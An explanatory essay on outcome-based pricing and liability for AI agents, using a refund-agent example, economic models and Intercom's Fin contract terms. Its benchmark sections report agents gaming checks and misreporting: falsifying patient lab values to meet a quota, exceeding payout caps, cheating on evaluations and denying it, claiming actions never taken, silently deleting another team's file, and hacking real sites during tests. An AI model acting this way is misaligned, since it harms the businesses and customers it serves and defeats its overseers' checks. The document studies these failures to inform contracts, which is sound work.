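# Outcome-based contracts and liability for AI-delivered services: do they reward providers for testing how agents behave?

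## What changes when a provider sells finished work instead of software

Under an outcome-based contract, the buyer pays for a defined result rather than for access, time or usage, as in an ordinary software contract. Companies that sell AI agents have begun to offer such contracts. These agents are AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks, including actions in other systems such as a payment ledger or a booking database. The results sold this way include closed customer-support cases, drafted legal documents and taxi rides.

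Up to three companies can be involved with a single agent. The model developer trains the underlying language model. The provider builds or operates the agent and sells its work. The deployer buys that work and makes the agent available to its own customers or staff. When the agent makes an expensive mistake, one of these companies or a bystander bears the loss. A provider can reduce its own losses by testing the agent's behaviour and fixing the problems it finds, or by arranging for someone else to pay. Selling results seems to give providers a reason to test, since they earn nothing when the agent fails. The strength of that reason depends on what counts as failure, and on contract and liability law as well as the price.

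Software companies have moved from one-time licences per user in the 1980s and 1990s to subscriptions in the 2000s, metered cloud use in the 2010s, and now payment by result, according to Jia's *Software's Fourth Pricing Revolution Emerging for AI Agents*. The older methods are still used alongside the new one. For example, Salesforce, a maker of business software, sells its Agentforce agent by the user, credit, conversation and resolution, according to Frontier's *Salesforce and monday.com Shift AI Agent Pricing Beyond Seats* (2026).

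### One wrong refund, three prices

Suppose an online shop uses an AI support agent and allows refunds within 30 days. A customer asks for $200 back on headphones bought four months ago, and the agent issues the refund. The prices below are invented, but the shop could plausibly buy the same agent at any of them.

| How the shop pays | Provider's fee after the wrong refund | Provider's fee if the agent gives up and a person takes over |
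|---|---|---|
| $100 per staff seat per month | unchanged | unchanged |
| $0.50 per conversation | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| $1 per resolved case | $1 | nothing |

In every row, the shop loses $200 and the provider keeps its fee. Under the per-case price, the provider earns as much as it would have for a correct answer, because a customer who has just received $200 has no reason to ask for a human.

Payment is less clear when the agent makes the opposite mistake and refuses a valid refund. If the customer demands a person, the provider goes unpaid. If the customer gives up and closes the window, payment depends on how the contract defines "resolved". Jia lists several ways to dispute pricing on completed work, although Ken Stillwell, an executive at the automation company Pegasystems, told the trade publication CIO Dive that it "cannot be disputed". The agent may half-solve the problem or solve it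 too slowly, or the customer may leave without confirming anything or come back a week later with the same complaint.

### Who owes the $200

Nothing in the price obliges the provider to make the shop whole. That takes a clause in the contract or a rule of law.

A *warranty* is a contractual promise about quality or conduct that gives the buyer a remedy if the provider breaks it. For example, the provider might promise that the agent will follow the shop's refund policy. An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from third-party claims. If the agent sent one customer's refund and home address to another, and the first customer sued the shop, an indemnity could oblige the provider to pay the shop's lawyers and any damages. A *service credit* is a smaller remedy that reduces the fees the shop owes when performance falls below an agreed level, say by 10% of the month's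 bill if more than 2% of refunds break the policy.

A *liability cap* limits what one party can owe the other, often to twelve months of fees. At 5,000 resolved cases a month, the shop pays $60,000 a year. If a faulty update causes the agent to wrongly grant 1,000 refunds of $200 each, the loss is $200,000. With a twelve-month cap, the provider owes at most $60,000 of that, however clear its warranty is, and the shop bears at least $140,000.

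Other duties come from the general law. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. The injured party has to prove the carelessness, for instance by showing that the provider never checked whether the agent could read purchase dates. Under *strict liability*, the injured party has to prove only the harm and its cause, and the provider's diligence is no defence. *Professional liability* is responsibility for loss caused by work below the standard expected of a competent member of a profession. Refund clerks have no such standard, but a court might well apply one if the provider also advised the shop on the tax treatment of its refunds, as an accountant would.

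Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that vendors of AI agents mostly still use standard software agreements, in which they promise that the service will be available but accept minimal risk for its output. The note contrasts them with outsourcing firms, which customarily back their staff's work with warranties, indemnities and service levels. Its examples of the gap are an agent that exceeds its authorisation and one that transfers money to the wrong recipient.

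### Non-delivery and harmful delivery

*Non-delivery* means the agent fails to produce the agreed result, such as when it passes a case to a human, and the provider earns no fee. *Harmful delivery* means the result counts as delivered but the agent caused a loss or broke a rule while producing it, such as by issuing a wrong refund.

An outcome fee by itself penalises only non-delivery. It depends on whether the case counts as resolved, not on the size of any loss, so a provider earns the same $1 whether its error causes a $20 loss or a $20,000 one. Paul Fisher, chief information officer of Seton Hall University, told CIO Dive that paying by result "incentivizes the partner to 'get it right'". He is right about non-delivery, because a provider that collects on 60 cases in 100 has a strong incentive to reach 70. But some of those ten extra cases involve customers who want something the policy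 forbids, and the easiest way to resolve them is to grant the request.

The shop may notice the errors and cancel, and the fear of losing the account puts real pressure on the provider, even though it isn't written into the contract. But that pressure works only as fast as the shop finds the errors, and few managers look for errors among the cases marked as solved.

Lawyers have faced a version of this problem since the 19th century. Under a contingency fee, an American lawyer earns a share of the recovery and nothing for a lost case, much like a price per resolution. Jia points out that the profession requires the agreement to be in writing and to explain which outcome triggers the fee and how to calculate it, and bans such agreements in criminal defence. A lawyer who wins by bribing a witness also meets the payment condition, so nobody relies on the fee to prevent bribery.

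*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) measured how often agents complete a task in a harmful way. It used a standard benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, in which an agent handles airline bookings or retail orders under a written policy, and rescored the runs marked as successes. A run kept its pass only if the agent had also obeyed the policy, described the policy truthfully, done what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the customer's stated wishes and answered the customer's questions. Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one of these checks. On retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, and Mistral-Large-3's fell from 68% to 16%, below that of a rival it had beaten on the ordinary score. GPT-5 repeatedly told customers it would do something and then never issued the command, while Mistral's model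 miscalculated refunds.

These figures should be discounted as a measure of financial harm, because Cao and colleagues count any violation as disqualifying, so a misquoted rule counts as much as an unauthorised payment. The three models also date from 2025. But the figures may understate the risk when a provider charges per resolved conversation. The benchmark checks the final state of the database against a correct answer, so an unwarranted refund should usually fail. The provider has no such answer to check against, so a wrong refund can pass as a resolved conversation.

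In *EAIR*, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to the example, on newer models. They simulated a company in which five service agents (support, retention, billing, service recovery and escalation) deal with the same customer in turn. Each agent may grant credits up to its own limit, and the company also caps the total per customer. The agents exceeded the shared cap in 47 of 60 runs, and all ten models tested did so at least once. The service task can still finish normally when this happens, so a per-case invoice would not reveal the breach. Under stronger performance pressure, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

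The same experiment suggests that the fault is fixable once someone looks for it. Ma and colleagues had one AI agent trace the failure in the logs, a second rewrite the workflow's controls and a third review the change. In 20 fresh runs with one model the cap held every time. (A new audit of those 20 runs turned up other things to report in nine of them, which is roughly what one expects from audits.)

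### Testing for alignment and testing for accuracy

Verifying alignment here means gathering evidence that an agent pursues its principal's aims within the authority it was given, even when breaking a rule would count as success. The principal is whoever the agent acts for, which in the example is the shop. A tester would want to know whether the refund agent stays within its limits when a customer pressures it, and whether it raises its resolution rate by means the shop would reject, such as paying off customers who complain or closing unresolved cases.

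Accuracy testing, which is more familiar, takes a thousand past requests with known answers and counts how many the agent gets right. For most of those requests, the correct answer also closes the case. An alignment test concentrates on requests where the correct answer leaves the case open and so lowers the agent's score. For example, it might present a furious customer who is a few days past the deadline to an agent that is technically able to pay and has been told that this week's resolution rate must reach 80%.

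*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 scenarios that follow this plan. In one, an agent recruiting for a clinical trial must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day. Eligible patients must have a lab value of 10.0 or below, but the database holds only 30 who qualify and 25 whose value is 10.5. The agent can edit the records. One model correctly identified the 30, then treated the other 25 values as data-entry errors, without evidence, and overwrote them with passing ones. It would have done well on an accuracy test, because it had correctly identified who was ineligible.

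Across twelve models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20, with GPT-5.5 at 21.2% and most models at 25% or more. Grok 4.20 still broke the rules in 56.4% of runs when the prompt only mentioned the target and its stakes, without ordering the agent to hit it. Li and colleagues warn against reading these numbers as incident rates in real deployments, because they designed the scenarios to tempt agents into violations. The spread between models is more useful to a buyer, because it shows that a test can reveal large differences between agents that look alike on a sales sheet.

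The two kinds of testing overlap in practice. An agent that misreads the return policy has an accuracy problem, and one that reads it correctly and pays anyway has an alignment problem, but the shop loses $200 either way and can't tell from its ledger which happened. The service agents that stopped checking the payment history under pressure could have had either problem. The tests differ mostly in the work they take. A test of alignment needs a tempting scenario, working tools and someone to read what the agent did, which takes more effort than writing an answer key. Whether a provider gains by paying for that test depends on how much of the loss it would otherwise bear.

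### How common payment by result is

Outcome-based contracts are not yet very common. Tom Coshow, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CIO Dive in 2026 that 19% of services buyers and 13% of seller-side agreements use outcome-based arrangements. Gartner projects that the share will stay below 25% through 2031. Coshow called the recent growth "more buzz than reality" and suggested that buyers ask whether the vendor is taking on any risk, since the arrangement has little point if it isn't.

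Other estimates are higher, mostly because the surveys covered different groups. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*, cite a survey of AI builders by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. The analyst firm HFS Research found that 68% of enterprises expect to sign an outcome-linked AI contract within twelve months. It also found that deals keep reverting to payment for time and materials because both sides find it safer. The contracts people already sign are better evidence than their expectations. In a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that Jia reports, 47% of enterprise buyers had trouble defining a measurable outcome.

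Large sellers are moving to outcome-based pricing. OpenAI has begun to let some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, such as a support interaction, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*. Zendesk, a support-software company, already bills only for cases its AI handles from start to finish.

Sequoia Capital's *Services*, a March 2026 essay by Julien Bek, a partner at the venture capital firm, makes the investors' case for selling finished work. Bek separates copilots, which sell a tool to a professional, from autopilots, which sell the work to the professional's client. A company might pay $10,000 a year for accounting software and $120,000 for the accountant who uses it. Across the economy, Bek says, customers spend six dollars on services for every dollar on software. The next general-purpose model could also include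 a software company's tool for free, while the same release would lower labor costs for a company that sells the work. Bek advises founders to start with tasks that businesses already outsource, since the budget exists and the buyer is used to purchasing a result.

This argument is persuasive about revenue but thin on liability. Bek notes that a professional who uses a copilot takes responsibility for the output, but never says who takes responsibility once the professional is gone. The advice about outsourced work makes this omission more serious, because the contractor whom the AI provider replaces may well have given the customer warranties and indemnities, and the new provider can take over the contractor's budget without offering the same protections.

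### Four questions for any such contract

Whether an arrangement rewards a provider for testing its agents comes down to four questions:

1. Which failures cost the provider money: non-delivery alone, or harmful delivery too?
2. What share of the full loss does the provider bear, after caps, exclusions and the victims who never claim?
3. Can the provider pass that share on, to an insurer, to the model developer or back to the deployer?
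4. What testing has anyone observed?

The fourth question is needed because a provider with a motive to test may not do so, and because some companies test for reasons unrelated to liability. For the support agent at $1 a case, under a standard software agreement with no warranty on the agent's conduct, the answer to the first question is non-delivery alone. The provider bears none of the $200, so it has no loss to pass on and would need a reason outside the contract to test for wrong refunds.

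## When bearing losses makes testing worth its cost

Even a provider that had to repay every wrong $200 refund might not look for them, because testing costs money and some errors never come to light. Testing pays for the provider when

s × d × N × Δp × H + fees saved > C

where

- *s* is the share of a loss that the provider bears once someone has traced the loss to its agent
- *d* is the chance that someone finds the harm and traces it
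- *N* is the number of tasks the agent handles
- *Δp* is the fall in the error rate from testing and fixing what the tests find
- *H* is the average harm per error
- *C* is the cost of the tests and the fixes

Suppose an agent handles a million tasks a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, at an average cost of $500 to the shop or its customers. A $200,000 testing programme that halves the error rate would avoid 500 errors and $250,000 of harm, a net gain to society of $50,000. The provider gains only if s × d is above about 0.8, which is a high threshold.

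| Provider's position | s | d | Provider's saving from testing | Worth $200,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No responsibility for losses | 0 | any | $0 | no |
| Bears half of each loss, half come to light | 0.5 | 0.5 | $62,500 | no |
| Bears every loss in full, half come to light | 1 | 0.5 | $125,000 | no |
| Bears every loss in full, nine in ten come to light | 1 | 0.9 | $225,000 | yes |

Fees hardly matter here. If each of the 500 errors would have cost the provider a $1 fee, avoiding them all saves another $500, which lowers the required s × d from 0.8 to 0.798. Wrong refunds earn their fee anyway, so avoiding them saves no fees. To justify this testing on fees alone, the provider would have to charge $400 a task.

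The threshold is C divided by N × Δp × H, so doubling the loss per error, H, halves it. If each error cost $5,000, s × d would need to exceed only 0.08. A provider that bore a tenth of each loss would then have reason to test, as long as nearly every error was discovered.

That last condition is hard to meet, and a warranty doesn't make it easier. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The models also failed to acknowledge the cheating, according to CyberScoop, and fewer than half called it wrong when a user challenged them. A shop that looks for wrong refunds by asking the agent will probably miss many of them.

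Several independent checks would do better. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) shows that the share of false success claims that get past a set of checks is at most the product of each check's chance of missing one. Two checks that each catch half of the false claims let through at most a quarter, and three let through at most an eighth. This limit holds only if the checks fail independently, and two AI reviewers built on the same model probably don't.

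In theory, a bigger payout can also make up for a low d. If the shop finds only half of the wrong refunds, a provider that owes double for each one found bears the full loss. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made this argument for punitive damages in 1998. But the shop can't easily write the doubling into its contract, because American courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that act as penalties.

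### Rare and very large losses

An average harm of $500 per error could come from 1,000 errors of about that size or from 999 trivial errors and one disaster. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gives a rough idea of how much the severity of harm varies. The site collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, and an AI classifier rated 79% of them negligible or minor and 3.4% severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. The reports are unverified, and people are presumably more likely to post about disasters than about small annoyances.

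A liability cap matters most for disasters. A failure that has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 million carries an expected loss of $500,000 a year. If the contract caps the provider's liability at $1 million, the provider's share of that expected loss is $10,000, so s is 0.02. Testing that removed the risk for $200,000 a year would leave society $300,000 better off and the provider $190,000 worse off. The cap would have to be $20 million for the provider to break even.

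The same $1 million cap would make no difference in the first example, where a year's errors total $500,000. A provider with a cap can therefore have good reason to work on frequent small errors but very little reason to look for the fault that could produce 100,000 of them in a week.

Agents may be more prone than human clerks to such clusters of failures. One update can change all of them at once, and bad behaviour can spread between agents that see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran networks of 256 agents whose work had to pass an automated check. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. In a separate experiment, 34% of agents cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat they could see.

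### Disclaimers as an alternative to testing

A provider can also spend money to lower s, its share of each loss. Suppose it bears all of each loss and nine in ten errors are discovered. Its expected bill for the year's 1,000 errors is $450,000. Testing costs $200,000 and cuts the bill by $225,000, for a net gain of $25,000. If the provider can instead pay its lawyers $30,000 to write disclaimers that reduce its share to a fifth, the bill falls by $360,000, for a net gain of $330,000.

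The disclaimers are clearly the better choice for the provider because they apply to all 1,000 errors, while testing prevents only half of them. They also weaken the provider's reason to test afterwards, since with s at 0.2, testing would save it only another $45,000. Society gains nothing from the disclaimers, which prevent no errors and just move $360,000 of losses to the shop.

A well-informed shop would expect the disclaimers to cost it an extra 36 cents per task, so it should demand 36 cents off the price. The provider would then have paid its lawyers $30,000 and gained nothing. The provider does gain when the buyer doesn't read the clause or can't estimate the error rate. It seems likely that buyers can't estimate it for a product as new as an AI agent, and the standard software terms that Faegre Drinker found in most agent contracts suggest that many buyers accept the risk with little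 resistance.

### Effort the buyer cannot see

The shop can count resolved cases but can't see whether the provider tested anything. Economists call this *hidden effort*. It leads to *moral hazard*, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss and can't observe the care taken.

Bengt Holmström's *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979) gives the standard analysis. Someone hires a worker, cannot see how hard the worker tries, and observes only a result that depends partly on luck. A flat wage gives the worker no reason to try. Pay that rises and falls fully with the result gives a strong reason, but it also makes the worker bear the risk of bad luck, and a worker who dislikes risk will want extra pay for that. The best contract lies between the two and bases pay on a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the observed result is with more effort and with less.

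Holmström also showed that adding a signal improves the contract if the signal carries information about effort that the result does not. For the shop, a random audit of resolved cases or a record of the provider's tests would be such a signal. By this reasoning, a contract that pays on the resolution count alone leaves out useful information.

One easy way to skimp is to answer with a cheaper model than the customer thinks it is buying. Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar (2026), in *Anytime Contracts for AI Services*, show that payment per success can encourage this. Suppose the client tries again after every failure and leaves after the first success. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, so if each attempt costs c, the finished job costs c/p. The provider collects its fee, α, exactly once, whichever model it used. Its expected profit is therefore

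α − c/p

The client pays the same fee for either model, so the provider prefers whichever has the lower c/p, regardless of the fee's size. Velasevic and colleagues take their figures from a coding benchmark.

| Model | Success per attempt | Cost | Cost per finished job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.61 | 27.03 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.50 | 8.05 | 16.1 |

The better model succeeds 1.22 times as often and costs 3.36 times as much, so the provider uses the cheaper one. The client waits through more failures and bears their cost.

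This depends on the client being willing to keep trying. If the client sends a fixed number of tasks and pays a fee α for each success, the provider earns an extra 0.11 × α per task by using the better model and pays an extra 18.98, so the better model is worth using when the fee is above about 173, in the same units as the costs. Customer support is close to this case when the customer gets one attempt before a human takes over, and closer to the first case when the customer keeps rephrasing the question until the bot gets it right.

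If clients can quit, paying only for an unbroken run of successes doesn't work either. A client who leaves at the first failure never owes anything, so the provider again picks the cheaper model.

As a remedy, Velasevic and colleagues propose applying the likelihood ratio to the whole record when the client leaves. The provider receives a fixed sum if the record is at least as probable under the promised model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. If the promised model succeeds 61% of the time and the cheaper one 50%, the provider needs a success rate of at least about 55.5% to be paid, so six successes in ten attempts are enough and five are not. The sum has to be larger when the promised model costs much more to run, or when the two models' records are hard to tell apart.

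Under this scheme, an honest provider can go unpaid after an unlucky run, and a more lenient threshold requires a larger payment. The client also needs enough bargaining power to impose the contract. The bigger limitation for the refund agent is that the record contains only passes and failures, so a wrong refund counts in the provider's favour.

### Work that nobody measures

Holmström returned to the problem with Paul Milgrom in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, the worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the rest, sometimes so much that a flat wage is better even when the available measure is accurate. Their best-known example is a teacher who is paid based on test scores and neglects the curiosity and creative thinking that the tests leave out.

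The refund agent fits this model well. If the provider's engineers raise the resolution rate from 60% to 70% on a million cases, the provider earns another $100,000 in fees, but it earns nothing extra if they halve the number of wrong refunds. An outcome fee may therefore lead the provider to put less effort into preventing harmful delivery than it would under a monthly subscription, where neither improvement directly brings in money.

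AI agents can also pass checks without doing the work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any others cheat. Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks for *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% honestly. A client paying per pass would have spent more than a third of its money on cheats, such as solutions the model had looked up on the internet.

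Su simulated what happens when someone pays for success without checking it. Each payment scheme was run 20 times, with a simulated personal agent working through 3,000 tasks in each run. The agent in the second row received a bonus of half the task's value whenever it claimed success.

| Payment scheme | Verified success | False share of claims | Net value to the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 5,269 |
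| Bonus for claimed success | 54.7% | 33.3% | −3,166 |
| Checks and a bonus for verified success | 63.2% | 14.8% | −766 |
| Checks, models and permissions matched to each task | 81.1% | 11.5% | 6,986 |

The unverified bonus cost the payer 8,435 units and brought almost no benefit. Checking helped, but the third scheme still lost money, partly because it checked every task, even those worth little. Su wrote the agent's response to incentives into the simulator, so the result is unsurprising and is best read as a worked example of the theory that includes costs.

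Su also tried the idea on two real language models in 240 runs, and describing rewards in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often the models succeeded. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) notes that money can align human workers with a goal, while an AI agent's response to incentives is less clear and depends on its training. A fee or a warranty therefore has to influence the people who decide what to test.

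### Providers that cannot pay

A contract can put the whole loss on the provider and still have little effect if the provider cannot pay for it. Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses this case. A company with $1 million in assets can lose only $1 million, so it treats a possible $50 million loss as a $1 million one. Its limited assets work like a liability cap that the buyer never agreed to and may not know about.

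Shavell found that the legal rule matters. Suppose $200,000 of testing would halve the yearly chance of the $50 million loss, from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the provider still pays if the loss happens, so testing saves it an expected 0.5% of its assets and is worthwhile only if those assets are at least $40 million. Under negligence, if a court would accept the testing as reasonable care, the provider owes nothing and saves the full 1%, so $20 million in assets is enough.

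Negligence therefore gives a fairly poor company the stronger reason to test, at least in theory. But it is hard for a victim to prove carelessness when the evidence is in the company's own test logs. That lowers d and could easily cancel the advantage. Neither rule gives a start-up with $1 million much reason to test. Someone else would have to back its promise, such as an insurer (which would then face its own moral hazard problem) or an escrow agent holding money in advance.

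### Warranties as signals of quality

Besides making the provider careful, a warranty can give the buyer information about the agent's reliability. Sanford Grossman's 1981 article *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* explains that covering failures costs less for a seller of reliable goods than for a seller of unreliable ones, so buyers have reason to suspect a seller who won't offer a warranty.

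With the figures from the first example, full cover costs a provider 25 cents per task if its agent errs on 0.05% of tasks, and 50 cents if it errs on 0.1%. If buyers will pay 40 cents extra per task for full cover, the provider with the lower error rate makes 15 cents a task on the warranty. The other loses 10 cents a task, so it does better to sell without a warranty.

A provider has to know its error rate to price the warranty, so it has a reason to test even if testing prevents no errors. But the warranty doesn't signal a low error rate if the provider couldn't pay a large claim, because then the promise costs it little however often its agent fails. Full cover also gives the buyer less reason to be careful. A shop that is reimbursed for every wrong refund has no reason to write a clear refund policy or look through the logs, so many providers would reasonably refuse to offer full cover.

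### Evidence from jet engines

For decades, airlines have bought engine maintenance under performance-based contracts. Under a traditional contract, the airline pays for labour and parts each time an engine needs work, so a breakdown brings the manufacturer extra revenue. Under a performance-based contract, the airline pays a rate per flying hour and the manufacturer covers the maintenance, so a breakdown brings the manufacturer extra costs.

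Jose Guajardo, Morris Cohen, Sang-Hyun Kim and Serguei Netessine compared the two kinds of contract in *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (2012), using records from a major engine manufacturer. Airlines choose their contracts, and those that expect trouble may prefer a fixed rate, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. The researchers therefore modelled the choice of contract first, then corrected for it when estimating reliability. Engines under performance-based contracts were 25% to 40% more reliable. The data pointed to more frequent scheduled maintenance and better work at each visit as the causes.

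This is good evidence that a provider responds when breakdowns cost it money. However, it comes from one manufacturer, and the estimate depends on how well the study corrected for which airlines chose which contract. Engines are also close to the ideal case for the inequality, because the manufacturer bears much of the loss by paying for the repair, and an engine that has to come off the wing is always noticed. Aviation regulators deal separately with failures that could cause a crash. The study supports outcome contracts for failures like a grounded engine, which are obvious and expensive for the provider, but a wrong refund filed under "resolved" is easy to miss.

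### What tests can reveal

Even a provider with every reason to test needs tests it can learn from, and rare errors make that hard because measuring them takes many runs. Telling an error rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% takes about 47,000 runs of each version, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. If the whole $200,000 were spent on these runs, there would be about $2 for each, including the cost of checking whether the agent behaved correctly.

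Tempting scenarios get around this by making bad behaviour common enough to count. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary as cheating. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared cache, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

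| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the large ones are hard to explain by chance. Faisal also notes that Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

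Public results like these lower C, because a provider choosing between models can use them to avoid the worst ones without running its own test. Using them may be worthwhile even for a provider that bears only a small share of the losses. But the table doesn't give the error rate of the provider's own agent, with its particular instructions and tools, when it serves customers who mostly aren't trying to make it misbehave.

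Kouremetis found that a prompt listing the forbidden behaviour and warning of automatic failure cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Adding such a prompt costs very little, but a prompt against cheating made four of the models cheat more, and a provider would have to inspect its own agent's runs to know whether it was using one of those models.

Tests can themselves cause damage when the agent has working tools. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that both companies said in the summer of 2026 that their models had hacked into real organisations or websites during routine safety testing. The UK institute had found another case, and its researchers could not yet tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

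That uncertainty affects what any test result is worth. An agent that thinks the customers are imaginary may break rules it would follow with real ones, so the test would exaggerate the danger. An agent may also behave better than usual because it suspects it is being tested. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says modern agents often cheat and reason explicitly about fooling the grader. A provider that keeps fixing its agent until it passes may have partly taught it to recognise the test.

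If half of the improvement in the first example disappears once the agent deals with real customers, the programme prevents only 250 errors and $125,000 of harm. It costs $200,000, so it isn't worth running even for a provider that bears every loss. Auditing a random sample of live refunds avoids this problem because it measures how the agent behaves with real customers, but by then the agent may already have given money away.

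## Customer-service agents paid per resolved conversation

Intercom, a customer-support software company, sells an AI agent much like the imaginary refund agent at $1 a case. The agent, Fin, launched in 2023, and Intercom charges $0.99 for each case it resolves. In April 2026, about 8,000 companies used Fin, which resolved two million customer issues a week, according to The Letter Two's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026). At list price, those resolutions would bring in roughly $100 million a year. The company has since renamed itself Fin, and Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy it for about $3.6 billion. Its published terms and help pages still use the name Intercom.

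### What Fin charges for

Intercom's *Fin pricing* describes two kinds of resolution. In a *confirmed resolution*, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an *assumed resolution*, the customer leaves without asking for more help and stays silent for 24 hours. Intercom charges $0.99 for either, at most once per conversation. It charges nothing if the customer asks for a person or writes that the problem persists.

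Intercom removes the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. This is generous, but it doesn't cover a customer who phones the shop or starts a new chat because the old one didn't help.

Intercom says that when a frustrated customer leaves, it counts the conversation as an assumed resolution and charges $0.99, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. Intercom's fee therefore depends partly on how well its own agent detects frustration. The shop can write its own rules for handing over frustrated customers, and Intercom recommends doing so.

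Intercom also charges $0.99 for a *procedure handoff*, in which Fin follows the shop's written steps and then passes the case to a person as instructed. For example, Fin might collect an order number and photos of the damage before alerting the returns team. This charge fixes part of the problem with outcome fees. If the shop's refund procedure sends every request older than 30 days to a manager, Intercom earns as much when Fin obeys the rule as when it wrongly grants the refund. But the shop has to anticipate the case in a procedure, because Intercom earns nothing when Fin hands a customer over under a general rule for the whole account.

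### Two guarantees of up to $1 million

Intercom's *Fin Guarantee* (2025) offers new customers who are unhappy with Fin a refund of what they spent on it, up to $1 million. To qualify, a customer must use Fin in at least 250 paid conversations and cancel within 90 days. Each customer can claim once, start-up and promotional plans don't qualify, and Intercom can withdraw the offer at any time.

A shop with 5,000 resolved cases a month would get back about $14,850 for the three months. That would cover 74 wrong refunds of $200, which is an error rate of about 0.5%. The guarantee does mean Intercom can lose money from harmful delivery, since a shop that discovers the wrong refunds in time can recover every fee, not just those for the bad cases. But the fee refund doesn't depend on the size of the shop's loss, and the shop has to give up Fin to get it. Fees are non-refundable after 90 days.

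Under the second guarantee, Intercom pays a customer in a special programme $1 million in cash if Fin resolves less than 65% of the customer's conversations, the rate Intercom's own studies found for human staff (*What is the Fin Guarantee?*). Customers must be in North America or Europe, have more than 250,000 conversations a month, use Fin with Intercom's or Zendesk's support software, and not have taken another Fin promotion.

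At 250,000 conversations a month, each percentage point of the resolution rate brings Intercom about $2,475 a month in fees. Getting from 64% to 65% also saves the company $1 million. Intercom therefore has a very strong incentive to raise the rate, which counts silent customers and wrong refunds as resolutions. Multitasking theory predicts that this incentive will draw effort away from work the rate doesn't measure.

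### Who pays for a wrong answer

Neither guarantee covers the shop's $200. In the product terms that took effect in August 2025, Intercom (2025) "makes no representations or warranties and provides no indemnities with respect to Output", meaning anything Fin writes. Businesses that use Fin must not rely on the output without checking it themselves, including by human review. This is hard because Fin answers in seconds, so the shop's customer has the reply before anyone at the shop reads it. Paying someone to check every reply would also defeat the purpose of a 99-cent resolution.

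Intercom's *Terms of Service* (2025) include a warranty that the service will work substantially as its documentation describes. If it doesn't, Intercom will try to fix it, or either side can cancel and the customer gets back its prepaid fees for the remaining term. Intercom excludes liability for lost profits and indirect losses and caps its other liability at twelve months of fees, even for claims of negligence. Under these terms, it indemnifies customers only against intellectual-property claims.

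The contract may even require the shop to cover Intercom's liability for what Fin writes. The product terms classify Fin's output as "Customer Data". Under the general terms, the shop is solely responsible for the accuracy and legality of customer data and must indemnify Intercom, without a cap, against third-party claims relating to it. If one of the shop's customers sued Intercom over something Fin wrote, the shop would therefore seem to have to pay. A court might read the clauses more narrowly, because the general terms define customer data as what goes into the service, and Intercom's larger customers may negotiate better terms.

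Intercom's *Service Level Agreement* (2025) covers Fin and sets a target of 99.8% uptime, which allows about 86 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Fin counts as available whenever it can generate text, whether or not the text is right. If Intercom misses the target two months in a row, the customer can cancel and recover prepaid fees for the unused term but gets no service credits.

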